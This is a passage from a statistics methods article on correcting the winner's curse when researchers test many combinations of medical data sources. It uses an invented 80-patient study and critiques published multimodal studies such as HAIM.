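A permutation test needs no standard error. It uses the same shuffling as the earlier check for leaks, but compares the real best score with the best scores from the shuffled data:

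1. Run the complete search on the real data and record the best score, here 0.78.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the 80 patients, so that 25 are still positive but no longer the same 25. Leave all the inputs as they are.
3. Run the complete search again on the shuffled data, including feature selection, tuning and all 15 combinations, and record the best score, whichever combination achieves it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
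5. Count the shuffles whose best score is at least 0.78, add one, and divide by 1,000.

The resulting p-value is the probability of a best score at least as high as the observed one if the inputs are unrelated to the outcome. If the best score reaches 0.78 in four of the 999 shuffles, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding one counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot be zero.

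The common mistake is to shuffle the outcomes but rerun only the winning combination, which compares the best of 15 real scores with single scores from shuffled data. In the invented study, an AUC from pure noise has a standard error of 0.070, so a single combination exceeds 0.615 in 5% of shuffles. With a correlation of 0.7 between the combinations' scores, the best of 15 exceeds 0.67 in 5% of shuffles. A winning AUC of 0.65 would therefore have a p-value of 0.016 if only the winner is rerun, and about 0.09 if all 15 are rerun and the best score is kept from each shuffle.

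These thresholds come from the formula for a fixed model. If the cross-validated scores varied 1.5 times as much, as in Rao and colleagues' noise experiment, the threshold for the best of 15 would rise from 0.67 to about 0.75. Rerunning the search accounts for both this extra variation and the true correlations between the combinations.

Repeating the search for every shuffle adds computing time. With 75 models per search, 999 shuffles require fitting almost 75,000 models. Using 199 shuffles reduces this to about 15,000 and still allows a p-value as low as 0.005. If some patients have several scans or visits, the researchers have to shuffle by patient instead of by row.

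A small p-value supports only the conclusion that at least one source is related to the outcome. It doesn't show that the true AUC is close to 0.78, that scans plus notes is the best combination, or that the scans add anything to the notes. If doctors already know that one of the laboratory values predicts response, they learn nothing new from the test.

### Lower bounds for several candidates at once

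Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, calculate a lower bound for the winner that uses the real correlations between the models. Their method needs a separate evaluation set, but it allows the researchers to score several models on that set and pick the best one. It works as follows:

1. Set the evaluation patients aside. Cross-validate all the candidates on the rest, keep a shortlist of promising ones, and retrain these on all the remaining patients.
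2. Use every shortlisted model to predict the evaluation patients' outcomes, and choose the model with the best score.
3. Draw evaluation patients at random with replacement, as many as there are in the set, and score every shortlisted model on the draw. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Convert each model's resampled scores into ranks between 0 and 1, so that a rank of 0.99 means a score near the top of that model's own range. Record the highest rank in each draw.
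5. Find the value that these highest ranks stay below in 95% of draws. It replaces the usual 95% as the confidence level for the winner.
6. Give more weight to the evaluation patients who make the winner look bad, until its actual score would be just barely surprising at the new level. The winner's score with those weights is the lower bound.

Steps 4 and 5 correct for the number of models. If the shortlisted models make nearly the same errors, their ranks rise and fall together, so the highest rank behaves much like a single one and the confidence level stays close to 95%. For 15 models, the level would be about 99.7% with independent errors and about 99.2% with a correlation of 0.7. Step 6, bootstrap tilting, replaces the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

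Rink and Brannath tested the method in 5,000 simulated studies per setting, with evaluation sets of 50 to 150 cases. In most settings, its bounds lay below the true performance at least as often as intended, and more reliably than those of the standard methods. For the AUC, the popular DeLong interval missed the true value too often even when only one model was on the shortlist. Evaluating several models led to slightly better final models than evaluating only the best one from cross-validation, especially in the smaller samples.

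Their example with real data shows how little the correction can lower the bound when models are similar. They trained 100 versions of one algorithm to recognise breast cancer from 523 cell samples, and evaluated the shortlisted versions on 175 others. The best accuracy was 96.0%. The tilting bound was 92.9% with one shortlisted model, 92.8% with six and 92.0% with 12. Correcting the ordinary tilting bound with a formula that treats the models as independent gave 91.3% for six models and 90.7% for 12.

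The invented study is too small for this method. An evaluation set made up of a fifth of the patients would contain only five positives, while the smallest set Rink and Brannath used for the AUC had 100 cases, about half of them positive. Using the 80 cross-validated predictions instead would go beyond what they tested, because those predictions come from several models and the bound is for one finished model.

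### A correction that depends on the competition

The Bonferroni correction is the same size for 15 close competitors as for one strong combination and 14 much weaker ones, although selection causes almost no inflation in the second case. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that is smaller when fewer combinations score close to the best. When the winner is far ahead of the others, their method gives the ordinary interval.

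The simplest version needs only the scores and a standard error. To find the lower end of the interval:

1. Calculate how far each candidate's score is below the winner's.
2. Calculate the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates, which is the distance from the score to the end of its interval.
3. If the weakest candidate is within four margins of the winner, stop and use this margin.
4. Otherwise, remove the weakest candidate and subtract a small amount from the permitted error rate, to cover the slight chance that it belonged in the contest.
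5. Recalculate the margin for the candidates that remain, and repeat from step 3.

The upper end is calculated similarly, but it excludes candidates that are more than two margins behind. The interval can therefore extend further below the winner's score than above it, which makes sense because that score is more likely to be too high than too low.

For a two-sided 95% interval in the invented study, the Bonferroni margin is 2.94 standard errors, or 0.19. A combination would drop out at the lower end only if it scored 0.77 below the winner, which means an AUC of about 0.01. None does, so the interval is the Bonferroni one, from 0.59 to 0.97. The study would need about 1,200 patients for a combination 0.20 behind the winner to drop out. A fuller version of the method can use the correlations between the errors, but with a correlation of 0.7 it raises the lower end only to about 0.60.

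The correction is more useful for large test sets with many weak candidates. Zrnic and Fithian applied it to public leaderboards of image classifiers and chatbots, where it gave narrower intervals for the winner than Bonferroni in all four examples. They also compared it with conditional inference, which uses the distribution of a candidate's score given that the candidate won. That method often gives intervals too wide to be useful when several candidates have similar scores.

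### Does adding a source help?

In most medical comparisons, whether another source is worth adding matters more than the winner's exact AUC. The natural test, called an ablation in machine-learning papers, is to remove one source and measure how much performance drops. Suppose in the invented study, notes alone have an AUC of 0.72 and scans plus notes have 0.78.

Comparing the two scores by their separate intervals wastes information, because both scores come from the same patients and much of their shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Each interval extends about 0.13 either way, so the two overlap almost completely. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, notes that a difference can be significant even when the separate intervals overlap, and recommends calculating an interval for the difference itself.

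The bootstrap gives such an interval. The researchers draw 80 patients with replacement, calculate both AUCs on the same draw, subtract one from the other, and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of the differences. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.051, so the gain of 0.06 has an interval of about −0.04 to 0.16. If the two scores came from different patients, the interval would be −0.12 to 0.24.

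In *GAMF-Net*, Zhuo, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare two ways of combining smartphone photographs of skin lesions with clinical data. Because many of the 1,373 patients had several photographs, they resampled patients and kept each person's photographs together. Their own model's balanced accuracy (the share of each lesion type identified correctly, averaged across types) was 2.6 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's, with an interval of −1.5 to 6.8. Its macro-F1 was 4.1 points higher, with an interval of 0.7 to 7.7.

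These intervals reflect variation from which patients happened to be in the test sets, but not how the results would change if the models were trained again, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. They did not calculate intervals for their ablations. Removing the patients' cancer history lowered balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of about ±4 points in the comparison they did resample.

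If researchers test all 15 combinations of four sources and compare the best one with notes alone, the inflation in the best score becomes part of the apparent gain. It is safer to choose which combinations to compare before seeing any scores. For example, they can compare the full set with each of the four sets that leave out one source.

Four tests still give four chances of a false alarm. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, like Bonferroni, but detects more real effects. The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That p-value and all later ones are not significant.

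| Source removed | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Scans | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Laboratory values | 0.040 | 0.025 | No |
| Gene expression | 0.400 | 0.050 | No |

Without any correction, three sources would count as significant. Bonferroni would compare every p-value with 0.0125 and keep only the notes.

### Two studies in which no source passed

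In *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction*, Patamia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects when one speaker in a conversation hands over to another. In one experiment, they used recordings of seven groups of three people, testing the system on each group in turn after training it on the other six. They scored the system with F1, which is 1 when it finds every handover and raises no false alarms.

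The full system had an average F1 of 0.510. Removing the measurements that identify speakers by voice lowered it to 0.481, and removing body movement lowered it to 0.496. Removing gaze raised it slightly, to 0.514. None of the ablations was significant after Holm correction. A comparison with a rival system was not significant either, because the correction raised its p-value from 0.0469 to 0.4688.

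With only seven groups, the ablations may have been unable to reach significance after correction for multiple tests. Patamia and colleagues compared their system with the rival system using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each group's difference and ranks the differences by size. The strongest possible result is for all seven groups to change in the same direction. If a source had no effect, that would happen by chance in 2 out of 2⁷ cases, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0156. They reported seven ablations, and Holm's first threshold for seven tests is 0.0071. If they used the same test for the ablations, no source could have passed, however useful it was. Passing would have required at least nine groups, and with exactly nine, all would have had to change in the same direction.

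*Multimodal Graph-based Classification of Esophageal Motility Disorders* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem in a more extreme form. It classifies about 1,800 swallows by 104 patients with disorders of the oesophagus, using pressure measurements, electrical impedance (which tracks the movement of what was swallowed) and information about the patient. The table gives the average F1 in percent, weighted by how common each class is, for three aspects of each swallow.

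| Sources | Wave pattern | Contraction | Pressure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 75.0 | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| Without patient information | 71.5 | 79.7 | 87.1 |
| Without impedance | 72.0 | 79.8 | 86.3 |
| Without pressure measurements | 57.1 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Pressure measurements alone | 74.7 | 81.2 | 86.7 |

Geiger and colleagues first used the Friedman test, which checks for any difference among the sets of inputs, and got p-values of 0.0088, 0.0106 and 0.0021. They then compared pairs of sets with the Wilcoxon test, and no pair differed significantly after Holm correction. With only five folds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so no pair could have reached 0.05 even without the correction.

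A non-significant ablation doesn't mean that a source is useless. Removing the pressure measurements lowered scores by 14 to 18 points on every task, and doctors use these measurements as the standard way to diagnose these disorders. Yet the drops were not significant, and neither were the effects of removing any other source. Krishnamachari makes the general point that a non-significant result is compatible both with no difference and with too little data to detect one.

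The results don't show that the other two sources help, either. Pressure measurements alone came within 0.3 to 1.8 points of the full model, while the full model's scores varied between folds with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 4.3 points. The Friedman result doesn't show that the other sources help, because the large loss without pressure measurements could alone produce it. The comparison also slightly favours the full model, because Geiger and colleagues chose their model design partly for its scores with all three sources on these same five folds. The full model's scores may therefore contain some selection luck that the reduced models' scores lack.

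Repeating cross-validation to get 50 differences instead of five would produce smaller p-values, but only by counting the same 104 patients repeatedly, which Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. A bootstrap that resamples patients and keeps each patient's swallows together would make better use of the data.

Researchers need a different test to show that a source is unnecessary. In Krishnamachari's procedure, they decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the hospital would not pay for gene expression unless it raised the AUC by more than 0.02. With 80 patients, the interval extends about 0.10 either way, which is too wide for a margin of ±0.02. Even if gene expression added nothing, the study would need at least 2,000 patients for the interval to fit.

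### Combinations that may be the best

The data often can't support naming a single winner. A study can instead report a set of combinations that contains the truly best one with 95% confidence. Zrnic and Fithian keep every candidate whose score is within two margins of the winner's. On a chatbot leaderboard ranked by how often users preferred each model's answers, their correction reduced the set from nine models to six, at 90% confidence. In the invented study, two margins are 0.39, and subtracting that from the winner's AUC also gives 0.39. The set would therefore include every combination with an AUC above 0.39, which is probably all 15.

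Paired differences leave a smaller set of combinations that could be the best, because they remove the errors that the combinations share. By Bonferroni's inequality, the chance that any of the other 14 combinations scores more than 2.69 standard errors of the difference above the truly best one is at most 5%. The standard error is 0.051, so this margin is 0.14. The researchers can therefore rule out any combination that scores more than 0.14 below the top score, which means below about 0.64.

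That set may still contain most of the 15 combinations, since the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by 0.126 even if all were equally good. But the hospital can justifiably choose from it on other grounds. If notes plus laboratory values scored 0.75, that combination could still be the best, and it needs no scanner. The Bonferroni bounds cover all 15 combinations at once, so they still hold if the researchers choose this one for its price. Its lower bound is 0.57, compared with 0.60 for scans plus notes.

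## What to write down before the comparison and what to publish after it

Corrections and confidence intervals depend on knowing everything the researchers tried, which usually only the researchers know. They can make this public by writing down a fixed plan before they see any scores and publishing every result afterwards.

### The plan

A combination that the researchers name in advance has no selection inflation, because they did not pick it for its score. The plan should therefore name one primary combination and one simpler baseline. For the invented study, it might look like this:

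| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary comparison | Scans, laboratory values and notes, against notes alone |
| Other combinations | The remaining 13, for exploration |
| Outcome and metric | Response to treatment within six months; AUC |
| Cases | The 80 patients with all four sources, 25 of them positive |
| Minimum for the ranking | 20 positive patients |
| Scoring | Five-fold cross-validation, plus nested cross-validation for the winner |
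| Selection rule | Highest AUC; in a tie, fewer sources |
| Smallest gain that matters | 0.05 |

Notes are the baseline because every patient already has them. The primary combination adds the two other sources that this hospital collects routinely. It leaves out gene expression, which would require a new test. The exploratory combinations need reasons too. The seven without notes help show what each source contributes, although a hospital that has notes on every patient would be unlikely to choose one of them.

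Writing down the smallest gain that matters can change the study before it starts. With 80 patients, the primary comparison has 80% power only if the true gain is about 0.14. Detecting a gain of 0.05 with the same power takes about 660 patients. If a gain that small matters, the researchers can look for a partner hospital, or go ahead and call the study exploratory.

Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary metric before running anything, and reporting the secondary metrics whether or not they favour the method. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, treats data preparation steps, such as selecting and transforming variables, as settings that researchers can tune towards a good result, just as they tune an algorithm. Sauer also raises the question of what to do when a method produces no score, which few plans mention. In a comparison of inputs, this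 happens when a test fold contains no positive patients for some combination.

### Shorter lists and simpler winners

With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors, the best of 15 equally good combinations scores about 0.063 too high. If only the eight combinations with notes can win, the inflation falls to 0.052. If the researchers also drop gene expression, four combinations remain and the inflation falls to 0.037, but they can no longer discover that gene expression works well with notes.

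Another option is the one-standard-error rule, which statisticians developed for pruning decision trees. The researchers subtract one standard error from the highest score and choose the simplest combination that scores above the result. In the invented study the standard error is 0.066, so if the best combination scores 0.76, they choose the one with the fewest sources among those scoring above 0.694.

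The rule reduces inflation because it often doesn't select the combination with the luckiest score. The size of the reduction depends on how the rule breaks ties between combinations of the same size. If all 15 combinations are equally good, the chosen one's score is about 0.04 too high when ties go to the higher score, and about 0.03 too high when they go to the cheaper combination.

However, the one-standard-error rule can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose notes alone have a true AUC of 0.70, and scans plus notes have 0.74. Researchers who pick the higher score end up with the weaker model in 22% of studies, but those who follow the rule end up with it in about 70%. Even if the scans raised the AUC by 0.10, researchers following the rule would reject them a quarter of the time. The rule makes sense when an extra source is expensive or unpleasant for patients, but much less sense when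 the source is free. Researchers have to commit to the rule beforehand, because otherwise they could choose to apply it only when they like the simpler model.

### Registering the plan and the finished model

Outsiders can trust a plan more if they can check its date. Boulesteix and Strobl urged researchers to publish analysis plans like those pharmaceutical companies write before clinical studies, and a public registry can record the date. A plan written after a first look at the scores offers little protection. Because many comparisons use existing data, researchers should also state in the registration who has seen the outcomes and whether anyone has already run a model on them.

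Researchers can still change the plan after registering it. If the software for reading scans fails and they replace it, they report the change and why they made it. They can also pursue an idea that comes up halfway through, as long as the paper labels it as exploratory.

Some researchers propose registering the finished model after development and before external validation. For the invented study, the entry would contain the frozen model, the code that prepares its inputs, the expected AUC (0.70, from nested cross-validation) and the plan to recruit 497 new patients. Registering at this stage suits predictive modelling well because the development phase can stay flexible. A team could still register five models and publish only the one that does well, so the paper should list every model the team registered for the same outcome.

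### Publishing every result

In *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, Dupuy and Simon (2007) advise researchers to report the estimates for all the algorithms they tested, "not just the most accurate". They reviewed 90 studies that related gene expression to the outcomes of cancer patients, 37 of which had fewer than 25 patients with a known outcome. They examined the 42 studies from 2004 in detail and found at least one basic statistical flaw in half of them. Of the 13 that used cross-validation to test their predictions, 12 had let the outcomes of the test cases influence the model.

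A talk three years later, *Over-optimism in biostatistics and bioinformatics* (Boulesteix, Jelizarow and colleagues, 2010), showed how much an unreported search can hide. The researchers took an idea of their own that had worked badly and tried 10 variants of it with 12 ways of selecting genes. On a prostate-cancer dataset, the best of the 120 versions had an error rate of 7.8%. The versions that had won on three other datasets had error rates of 11.5% to 15.2% on the prostate data. Some of the gap may exist because the winning version suits prostate data, but readers who saw only the 7.8% would have no way to tell.

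In the same talk, Boulesteix quoted the advice to report everything and replied that a full set of error rates may confuse readers. The earlier paper with Strobl explains that a long list takes up space and leaves readers unsure which estimate is right. An average is shorter, but researchers can lower or raise it by adding variants of good or bad methods.

Boulesteix and Strobl would instead report the best result beside the best result typically obtained when the outcomes are shuffled. For their colon-cancer data, they would write that gene expression reduced the lowest error from 31% to 11%. Like a permutation test of the whole search, this comparison accounts for the number of methods tried. But the 11% is still the lowest of 124 error rates, so readers also need a corrected score.

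A paper can avoid the confusion and still report everything by stating the planned result first and listing every result in a table. The table below shows invented results for the 15 combinations and for PET scans, a fifth source that the researchers tried but abandoned because only 15 patients had them. The intervals are wide enough to cover all 15 true AUCs at once in at least 95% of studies.

| Combination | Cases (positives) | AUC | Interval |
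|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, notes (highest score) | 80 (25) | 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| Laboratory values, notes | 80 (25) | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| Scans, laboratory values, notes (primary) | 80 (25) | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Scans, notes, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Notes (baseline) | 80 (25) | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| All four sources | 80 (25) | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| Notes, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.71 | 0.52 to 0.90 |
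| Laboratory values, notes, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| Scans, laboratory values | 80 (25) | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Laboratory values | 80 (25) | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Scans, laboratory values, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.86 |
| Scans | 80 (25) | 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.85 |
| Laboratory values, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.65 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| Scans, gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.83 |
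| Gene expression | 80 (25) | 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.81 |
| Notes, PET scans (abandoned, not ranked) | 15 (5) | none | 12 of 15 correct, 52% to 96% |

A few more figures belong directly under the table:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Configurations tried, including abandoned ones | 16 |
| Primary combination minus baseline | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |
| Highest AUC, uncorrected | 0.76 |
| Nested cross-validation of the whole selection | 0.70 |
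| Average best AUC with shuffled outcomes | 0.57 |

Under the one-standard-error rule, the researchers would have chosen notes alone here, since its score of 0.72 is above the 0.694 cutoff. They therefore have to report which rule they used to pick the winner, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the scores.

### Averages by number of sources

An average over many combinations is less inflated by chance than the highest score. Researchers can manipulate an average by adding variants, but that is harder here because four sources always give the same 15 combinations. In the table, the average AUC rises from 0.67 for single sources to 0.70 for pairs, 0.71 for triples and 0.72 for all four, which looks like evidence that more data sources are better.

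But nearly all of the apparent benefit of more sources is due to notes, which larger combinations are more likely to include. Notes are in one of the four single-source models, three of the six pairs and three of the four triples. Among the combinations with notes, the averages are 0.72, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.72 for one, two, three and four sources.

A better summary compares each combination with the same combination plus one source, which gives seven pairs for each source. Adding notes raises the AUC by an average of 0.07, adding scans by 0.016, and adding laboratory values by 0.01. Adding gene expression lowers it in all seven pairs, by an average of 0.024. All seven differences come from the same 80 patients, so a paper should report each average with an interval computed by resampling patients.

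### Two ways to write the result

Krishnamachari contrasts the claim that one scheduling method "improves mean latency by 60%" with a longer version that gives the number of runs, the range of results across workloads and the conditions in which the advantage shrinks. The same can be done for the invented study. A misleading version of its result would be:

> A model combining scans and notes predicted treatment response with an AUC of 0.76. Adding scans to notes improved the AUC by 0.04, which shows the value of multimodal data.

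Both numbers are in the table, but the researchers chose the combination after seeing 15 scores, and the gain of 0.04 includes the winner's luck. A sound version is:

> In the planned comparison of 80 patients, 25 of whom responded, adding scans and laboratory values to notes changed the AUC by 0.01 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.11). A worthwhile gain of 0.05 is therefore possible but unproven. Scans plus notes scored highest of 15 combinations, with an AUC of 0.76, but nested cross-validation of the whole selection procedure gave 0.70.

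### How the best score grows with the search

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, study how the best score rises with the number of configurations tried. From the scores of all B configurations, they estimate the best score that a researcher would have found by trying only n of them. With the scores sorted from lowest, x₁, to highest, x_B, the estimate they recommend is

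Σ xᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The term (i/B)ⁿ is the probability that n random draws from the list all come from its i lowest scores. Subtracting the same term for i − 1 gives the probability that xᵢ is the highest score drawn. For the 15 AUCs in the table, the expected best score is 0.70 after one try, 0.72 after two, 0.74 after four and 0.75 after 15. The last figure is below the top score of 0.76 because draws can repeat, so some sets of 15 miss that score.

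An alternative formula that assumes runs are drawn without repeats is correct on average, but its estimates vary more. Dodge and colleagues compared the formulas on two text classifiers, using 100 tuning runs for each. When they drew only 15 to 30 of those runs, the alternative more often gave the worse classifier the higher estimate.

The curve is most useful for checking whether a comparison was fair. If a team tried 45 settings for the primary combination and one for the baseline, the team should compare the two at the same number of tries. The curve does not replace a corrected score, because it would rise even if all 15 combinations were equally good and so can't separate better configurations from luckier ones. It also assumes that researchers try configurations in random order, but most would start with the combinations they expect to work.

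### What the reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents the main guideline for medical prediction models, a checklist of 27 items with 52 subitems. Under this guideline, researchers should explain why their sample was large enough for the research question, separately for developing and evaluating the model. They should also give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, report performance with confidence intervals, and say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or state that there are none.

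The checklist's item on model selection calls for reporting all the steps in building the model, including tuning. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) specifies that researchers who develop several models should describe how they chose the one they put forward, and that those who compare models should explain their criteria for calling one superior. Researchers should also say whether the internal validation repeated every step of model building.

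These rules cover reporting, and Collins and colleagues stress that they do not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. They refer readers to a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging quality. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both parts include a question about whether the sample size was reasonable, and the evaluation part includes one about whether researchers repeated all the development steps during resampling. Choosing the inputs is one of those steps, so a study that reports the winning combination's ordinary cross-validated score should get a "no" on this question. That counts against the study, but the assessor still decides how serious the risk of bias is.

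Outside medicine, *REFORMS* offers recommendations for machine learning in any scientific field. Its checklist has 32 questions, each paired with guidelines.

None of the 52 subitems of TRIPOD+AI or the 34 questions of PROBAST+AI mentions combinations of data sources or reporting the total number of configurations tried. Researchers can still fit this information into TRIPOD+AI's existing items. The plan belongs under the protocol item, the selection rule under model building, and the full table under model performance, or in a supplement if the journal has no room for 16 rows.

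## Judging three published comparisons

A reader who has only the finished paper can still ask how many configurations the researchers tried, how many cases they tested them on, how they chose the best one and which data they scored it on. Three studies that tested every combination of their data sources show how much the answers matter.

Soenksen and colleagues built HAIM (Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine) from the records of a Boston hospital. Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues predicted how patients with advanced lung cancer would fare on immunotherapy (*Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction*, 2025). Li, Herold and colleagues predicted survival in 14 types of cancer from molecular data (*Does combining numerous data types in multi-omics data improve or hinder performance*, 2024).

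| | Soenksen and colleagues | Captier and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 11 | 4 | 5, plus clinical data in every model |
| Configurations | 1,023 or 2,047 per outcome | 66 or 88 multimodal models per outcome | 155 per cancer type |
| Cases | 557 to 45,050 samples per outcome | 75 to 80 complete patients | 106 to 735 patients per cancer type |
| Scoring | Five random test sets of 20% | Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times |
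| Main claim | More sources give higher AUCs | Combined sources beat the best single source | A few sources are enough |
| Patients from outside the original data | None | None | None |

### HAIM: thousands of models on the same test sets

Soenksen and colleagues tuned their models carefully. In each of five random splits, they used only the training part to choose among 24 settings of XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They kept all of a patient's samples on the same side of the split. They write that "the test set remains unseen at the level of each model", and that this minimises overfitting in model selection.

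That is true of any combination chosen in advance, and of an average over many combinations. But every combination for an outcome was evaluated on the same five test sets, so anyone who picks the one with the highest AUC is using test data to choose it.

The inflation could be large for fractures, the smallest task. If a third of the 557 samples show a fracture and every combination has a true AUC of 0.70, the AUC measured on a test set of 111 samples has a standard error of 0.055. Averaging over five overlapping test sets lowers this to about 0.033. The best of 1,023 combinations would then score about 0.03 too high if the combinations' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.06 too high if the correlation is 0.7. If only a tenth of the samples show a fracture, the inflation rises to about 0.06 and 0.10. Real differences between the combinations would lower all four estimates.

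The best score for predicting death within 48 hours is much less prone to inflation. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) count 1,229 deaths among 45,036 samples in nearly the same data. If all 2,047 combinations had a true AUC of 0.86, the best measured AUC would be only 0.01 to 0.02 too high. Samples from the same patient resemble one another, so the real limit on this inflation is somewhat higher.

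The researchers made one choice outside the tuning procedure, keeping XGBoost because it did best of the seven algorithms they tried in preliminary runs. If those runs used the test patients, all the AUCs may be slightly too high, but this would barely affect the comparison between combinations.

### What the HAIM averages can support

The paper's main claim is that models with several sources outperform single-source models by 6% to 33%. The claim compares averages, so selection luck does not explain the difference. But the baseline, the average single-source model, is weak because the sources range from six demographic variables to the output of a neural network that other researchers had already trained to read chest X-rays. A hospital that already has X-rays would want to know how much the other sources add to them.

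The averages may also rise for the same reason as in the invented study, where larger combinations were more likely to include notes. For the chest diagnoses, four of the ten sources are X-ray summaries, which could have the same effect. A single random source is an X-ray summary 40% of the time. A random pair includes at least one 67% of the time, a random triple 83%, and a random set of four 93%. Any set of seven or more must include one. If only the X-ray summaries improved the predictions and the other sources did no harm, the average AUC would still climb steadily with the number of sources.

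Soenksen and colleagues used Shapley values and found that images contributed most to the chest diagnoses. A source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the AUC over all the orders in which the sources could be added to the model. Every modality had a positive value for every outcome, which they present as a reason to collect more kinds of data. But redundant sources get positive values too. If two identical sources each raise the AUC from 0.5 to 0.7, and both together also give 0.7, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, although the hospital could drop either one without lowering the AUC.

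They also observe that AUCs vary less between combinations as the number of sources grows. This is partly because larger combinations share more of their sources. With ten sources, any two different sets of nine have eight in common, so their models can hardly differ much, while two different single-source sets share no sources.

In one comparison, the paper plots the best single-modality model for each outcome beside a "typical" multimodal one. This selection works against the paper's claim, because any luck in the best single-modality score makes the advantage of combining sources look smaller than it is.

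### Later work on the HAIM data

Palo and colleagues, at Oxford, tested the mortality result more fairly. They grouped the sources into four kinds and chose their models without using the 1,298 patients set aside for testing. The best single kind, time series such as heart rate and laboratory values, had an AUC of 0.793. Simply joining all four kinds gave 0.860, and their own fusion method gave 0.869. The fusion method's average AUC rose from 0.743 with one kind to 0.805 with two, 0.843 with three and 0.869 with all four.

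The make-up of the averages cannot explain the gain here, because the baseline is the best single kind of data. The gain is also about four times its standard error, if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the samples are independent. HAIM's claim that several sources beat one therefore holds up well for 48-hour mortality, at least in this hospital.

The gain is less certain by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the few patients who die at the very top. Time series alone scored 0.212 and all four kinds joined scored 0.245, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. Palo and colleagues also warn that some of the ready-made HAIM features may include information recorded after the prediction is made. That would inflate the score of every combination containing those features, and correcting for the number of combinations would not remove the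 inflation.

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, found less benefit from combining sources in general. They tested 19 published fusion methods and a simple one of their own on nine datasets, including HAIM's laboratory values and X-rays. Pooling the datasets, they estimated a 53% probability that their simple combined model beat the best single source by more than one percentage point, and a 41% probability of the reverse. Luck may have raised the single-source score somewhat, since the baseline in each dataset was the best performer out of as many as 23 sources. Even so, the gain in HAIM's mortality task clearly can't be expected everywhere.

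The MIT group's follow-up is harder to interpret. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, reran HAIM on five outcomes and got an average AUC of 0.799. Having language models summarise each patient's records before the prediction step raised the average to 0.903. The AUC rose by between 0.135 and 0.194 for three chest diagnoses, but by only 0.027 for mortality and 0.019 for length of stay.

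These gains come from different versions of the system, because Petridis and colleagues tested four and quote the best one for each outcome. The version behind the 0.903 average improved mortality prediction by 0.013 and length-of-stay prediction by 0.014. Part of the large improvement for the chest diagnoses may come from text that already contains the answer. One of the sample explanations, for fluid around the lungs, quotes radiology reports that name the condition, and the original study had kept such reports out of these tasks. However, the new system used only records from before the chosen scan, and an earlier report can be legitimate evidence. The study included no patients from another hospital, so it does not test whether HAIM's results carry over elsewhere.

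### Captier and colleagues: 0.81 against 0.75

The lung-cancer study had 317 patients and four sources of data: clinical records, PET/CT scans, digitised tissue slides and RNA measurements of gene activity. Only 80 patients had all four. Captier and colleagues trained on all the patients but scored every combination of sources only on those with all four, which kept the comparison fair. For predictions of death within a year, they could use 77 of these 80 patients.

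Averaging the predictions of separate tree-based models for clinical data, scans and RNA gave the best result, an AUC of 0.81. The best single source was RNA, with an AUC of 0.75.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers used eight strategies, which differed in the algorithm, the fusion method and whether they selected features first. Applying each strategy to the 11 combinations of two or more sources gives 88 multimodal models. For survival times, they used six strategies, which gives 66 models. They mostly used fixed settings instead of tuning each model, which kept the number of candidates from growing much further.

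The printed error bar of ±0.03 is only the spread across 100 random divisions of the same patients. If 23 of the 77 died within a year, which roughly fits their median survival of 846 days, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.065, about twice the printed figure.

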